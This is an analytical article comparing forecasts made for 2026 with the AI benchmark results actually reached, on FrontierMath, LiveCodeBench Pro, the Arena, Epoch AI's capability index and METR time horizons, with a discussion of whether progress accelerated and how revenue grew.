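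The forecasts for Tier 4 changed much more. In May, Manifold's traders gave a 16% chance of a best score of 80% or more, including 4% for 90% or more. On 16 June, a different Manifold contract gave a 98.9% chance of at least 80%. Vellum, an AI software company, quotes scores from OpenAI's table for the corrected Tier 4: 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI elsewhere rounds to 98%. These percentages match 30, 36 and 40 solved problems out of 41, so GPT-6 Astra seems to have missed only one. The range of 90% or more, which traders gave a 4% chance in May, is now almost certain to win unless the resolver uses the old version of the test or rejects the score for another reason.

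A rough calculation helps to separate better models from better problems. Suppose that every faulty problem had counted as a failure and that the corrected ones are as hard as the rest. A model's score on the corrected test would then be:

corrected score = old score / share of problems that were sound

About 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound, and dividing the December record of 40.7% by that share gives a corrected score of 71%. For Tier 4, 62% were sound, and the same calculation raises 18.8% to 30%. This probably exaggerates the effect of the correction, because models will not have lost points on every faulty problem.

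If these assumptions are about right, better models therefore explain at least 67 points of the 79-point rise in the Tier 4 record. The correction may have mattered much more for Tiers 1–3. It wouldn't have raised the December record to 80% by itself, but even an excellent model might have scored below that threshold on the uncorrected test. The traders who bought at 86% in April were probably right about the models, but they were also lucky that Epoch AI corrected the test.

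The Manifold list's creator plans to resolve all its questions around 1 January 2027, so reaching a threshold doesn't resolve a question immediately. Polymarket's 90% contract very probably reached its threshold as well, since a model that solves nearly all of the hardest tier should do at least as well on the easier ones. Anyone who bought at 23 cents would then make a large profit.

### A coding benchmark and the Arena

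LEAP's experts missed by even more on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% forecast for 2030. The institute will resolve the 2026 question at 33% or higher. GPT-5.2 came out nine days before the survey closed, but many panelists had presumably answered by then.

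The size of the miss is uncertain because the sample was small. GPT-5.2 got this score by solving five problems from the third quarter of 2025, and a reader of the institute's post pointed out that there were only 15 in total. A standard 95% interval for five successes in 15 attempts runs from about 15% to 58%, which barely excludes the experts' forecast.

The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, so its lead over any single earlier model overstates how much AI systems as a whole improved. The benchmark's problems also change over time. A later set may be harder, but a lower score on it won't lower the answer, because only the highest score counts. This favours high forecasts, since one lucky result on any of several small sets is enough.

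On 25 April, Polymarket's traders gave a 54% chance that the record Arena score would reach 1550 by the end of December. In June, Kalshi's traders gave a 67% chance that it would do so by the end of June. Traders seem to have become much more optimistic within two months, though the two contracts may use different versions of the rating.

### Forecasts and values in early December

In early December, the deadlines for all of these questions were still in the future. "Reached" means a published score meets the threshold, whether or not the resolver has accepted it.

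| Question for 2026 | Date of forecast | Forecast | Value so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record ECI score, Cotra | January | 169 | 174 | Open, forecast exceeded |
| Record ECI score, Manifold | 25 March | 172.1 | 174 | Open, forecast exceeded |
| Record ECI score, Manifold | 19 April | 174.0 | 174 | Open, one point below an edge |
| Longest 50% horizon, Cotra | January | 24 hours | At least 16 hours (May) | Open, at METR's measuring limit |
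| 50% horizon above 20 hours, Manifold | 16 June | 96% | At least 16 hours (May) | Open, at METR's measuring limit |
| Horizon doubling time, Manifold | 8 March | 3.9 months | 3.7 months on data up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Open |
| Longest 80% horizon, LEAP experts | April–May | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours (May) | Open |
| Longest 80% horizon, LEAP superforecasters | April–May | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours (May) | Open |
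| Longest 80% horizon, public | April–May | 3 hours | 3.1 hours (May) | Open, forecast exceeded |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at 80% or more, Manifold | 19 April, 16 June | 86%, then 99% | 40.7% (December 2025, old version) | Very probably reached |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at 90% or more, Polymarket | May | 23% | 40.7% (December 2025, old version) | Very probably reached |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 at 80% or more, Manifold | 16 June | 98.9% | 97.6% | Reached |
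| FrontierMath Tier 4 at 90% or more, Manifold | May | 4% | 97.6% | Reached |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), LEAP experts | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% | Open, will resolve at 33% or more |
| Arena score of 1550 or more, Polymarket | 25 April | 54% | Above 1500 (April) | Open |

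## What the record says about the pace of measured progress

Many forecasts for 2026 were too low, but that doesn't mean AI progress has sped up. Progress can be fast, faster than forecast, or faster than before, and any one of these can be true without the others. The table illustrates this with three made-up indices.

| Usual yearly rise | Forecast rise | Actual rise | Fast? | Faster than forecast? | Accelerated? |
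|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 20 points | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 points | 5 | 4 | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the index in the first row rose from 100 to 120 to 140, and a forecaster extended the line and correctly predicted 160. Progress was very fast, but the result gives no reason to think its pace has changed. The same result would surprise a forecaster who expected a slowdown, as in the second row.

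The ECI record of 174 exceeded Ajeya Cotra's forecast but matched Manifold traders' April forecast, so how surprising it was depends on whose forecast we use. To find out whether progress accelerated, we have to compare the record with the index's past values.

### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI has found good evidence of one acceleration. It took the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025 and compared a straight line through them with a line that bends once. The bend fit best at 8 April 2024, when the rate of increase went from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio, so the speed-up is fairly well established but its size is uncertain.

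In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to earlier types of model, which gained 6. The contrast is larger than in the first analysis, probably in part because the slower line includes models such as GPT-4.5, which came out after reasoning models had already taken the record.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for acceleration by fitting eight types of curve to the older data and checking how well each predicted the newer data. It found acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in the fourth measure, which is based on the coding test WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused on training for. It also had only about a year of results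 from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have been hard to detect.

A pair of straight lines predicted best on the three accelerating measures, but several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models on the results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

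The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning follow it. But Epoch AI's interval for when growth in the ECI sped up is 17 months wide and ends only weeks before that release. The timing is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the main cause.

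### Whether the pace changed again in 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend, as Bogaart and colleagues noted, but models' scores scatter around any trend. Epoch AI's 90% range, which allows for this scatter, runs from about 164.4 to 173.9 for a new record on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that range, and a new record should score that high or higher about one time in twenty if the trend has not changed.

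That is less impressive than it sounds, because six models set records between February and November 2026. If each had an independent 5% chance of exceeding its range, there would be a 26% chance of at least one doing so. But GPT-6 Astra was also nearly four points above the line, so the last two records both point towards faster progress.

The estimated pace depends on the starting point. Up to Claude Fable 5.2, the record rose at 21 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 22 from GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and 27 from Claude Fable 5 in June. Anyone who picks the June model because it gives the steepest line will find an acceleration even in noisy data.

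A single jump can also look like a faster pace. If the ECI jumped once and now rises 14 points a year, it will reach about 190 at the end of 2027, compared with about 205 if it continues to rise 27 points a year. Both explanations fit the November score equally well, and only the scores of later models can distinguish them.

*Over eight months of progress in two* gives a reason to expect that some jumps won't last. Its example, Anthropic's Mythos preview, was well above the trend and may have used an unusually large amount of computing power for an Anthropic model. If so, later models could return to a slower pace as computing power returns to its own trend.

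The best evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff examined data for 11 weeks. They used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which included models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

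According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses put the effect anywhere from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Multiplying Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year by 1.4 gives about 20 points a year, close to the pace of the public record since December. The two figures rest partly on the same models, so they don't confirm each other independently.

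Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

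Anthropic has probably accelerated, but the public ECI record isn't yet strong evidence that the whole field has. Zvi is more convinced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

### What a constant number of points means

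The points come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to the scores, so a steady rise of 14 points a year does not mean steady gains in the share of tasks solved. On any one benchmark, a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of solving a task by a fixed factor. On the FrontierMath curve from the earlier worked example, 14 points multiply the odds by about 12. If a model solves 10% of the problems, its successor a year later would solve 56%, and the next year's would solve 94%.

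Progress that is steady in ECI points accelerates when measured as a time horizon in hours. The time horizon has doubled with roughly every 4.5 to 5 ECI points, so 14 points a year means about three doublings. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in a year and 64 hours in two. We can't tell from the data which scale is the right one.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI's equal intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores show which model is better but not by how much, so claims about points per year are meaningless. The essay compares this to the question of whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the one from 130 to 145.

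It also suggests that the speed-up of 2024 could be partly an artefact of the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, most of them about mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the mix of tests shifted towards what the new models did best, the index would rise faster even if their other abilities didn't improve any faster.

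METR's time horizon may have a similar flaw. It combines very short tasks with longer ones, and its trend gets steeper at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the trend would get steeper there even if progress were steady. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

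The essay calls its own case far from conclusive. The ECI's separate slopes are meant to correct for sharper tests, and the same pattern would appear if the models had really improved faster. This matters a lot to anyone who reads a Manifold price as a forecast of how capable AI will be, though not to someone trading there.

### From benchmark scores to 2030

Half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. The AI Futures Project said this would "naively" mean the world is on track for such machines in 2030.

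The inference only works if people who expected a later date made worse forecasts, and in Epoch AI's comparison they didn't. The two groups predicted equally well, so the survey gives no reason to favour one group's view of 2030 over the other's.

The groups disagreed somewhat about benchmarks. Respondents with earlier dates tended to forecast higher scores, for example on FrontierMath, so a very fast or very slow year could have favoured one side. A year with no progress would have counted especially against the 2030 view. The survey result rules out such a year, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps will happen on time.

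The main limitation of a high score is that it doesn't show that a machine can do every job. The survey's definition covers every task that human workers do, seemingly including physical ones, but none of its five benchmarks tests a robot. Extending the ECI trend to the start of 2030 gives a record score of about 212. That is three times as far above GPT-5's score as GPT-5's is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but nobody has established what a model with that score could do.

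### Faster than experts expected, slower than *AI 2027*

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. At about the same time, however, progress was slower than the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues estimated that it had been about 65% as fast on the measures in their scenario.

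Progress can be faster than experts expected and slower than a scenario projected, because the two forecasts were very different. Suppose an index rises by 14 points in a year. Experts who predicted 7 points expected half the actual rise. A scenario that projected 21.5 points overestimated progress, since the actual rise was 65% of that. Neither comparison shows whether the index rose faster or slower than it had the year before.

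The actual forecasts follow this pattern, though they concern different benchmarks. The institute based its conclusion on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), where a model soon reached more than twice the experts' forecast for 2026. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The institute's panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, almost twice the median expert's forecast.

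The 65% figure depends on how the results are averaged. The AI Futures Project averaged them within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project prefers 65% because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less informative than AI systems' abilities.

METR's 80% time horizon grew about as fast as the forecast's model predicted, at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, but that curve was plotted incorrectly, so comparing against it makes progress look slower than predicted.

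The paper also uses the 65% figure to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes the rest of the scenario is right apart from its speed, but the 2025 results test only the opening stages.

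The grade may also be out of date. In November, Zvi read METR's estimate for Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which is close to METR's number, but the two aren't directly comparable because METR's figure measures how fast one company's benchmark scores rise.

### The test from revenue

The same respondents forecast benchmarks well but misjudged AI's effects on revenue and public concern. They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion, and overestimated public concern.

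The revenue miss was large, but roughly in proportion to the worst benchmark miss, which was on Cybench. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, and it grew 6.5-fold. Measured in doublings, forecasters expected about two-thirds of the growth that occurred. On Cybench, they expected a rise of 27 points, or 57% of the actual 47-point rise. The survey's good record on the other benchmarks can hide how large its errors could be on a single question.

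*AI 2027* had the reverse result. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue was close to the actual figure, which the AI Futures Project puts at about $20 billion. The other forecast had roughly the right benchmark scores but the wrong revenue, so benchmark scores and revenue are only loosely linked.

Part of the difference arises because the forecasts covered different companies. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.6-fold in 2025, from roughly $5.5 billion. If Anthropic's had grown at the same rate from $0.9 billion, the total would have been about $23 billion. Roughly half of the survey's error therefore came from the much faster growth of OpenAI's competitors, mainly Anthropic. Benchmark scores were of little use in predicting which company customers would choose.

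Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones. The revenue figures suggest otherwise, since even respondents who expected a lot from AI forecast too little revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it also depends on prices and on how many customers are only experimenting, but unlike a benchmark score, it shows what people will pay for.

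Revenue growth has accelerated more clearly than the ECI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

Combined revenue growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company starts at $5.5 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts at $0.9 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second, because the faster company makes up more of the total. Todd thinks this explains much of the recent acceleration, with Anthropic as the faster company. Whether the acceleration continues depends on how long Anthropic can keep growing 10-fold a year.
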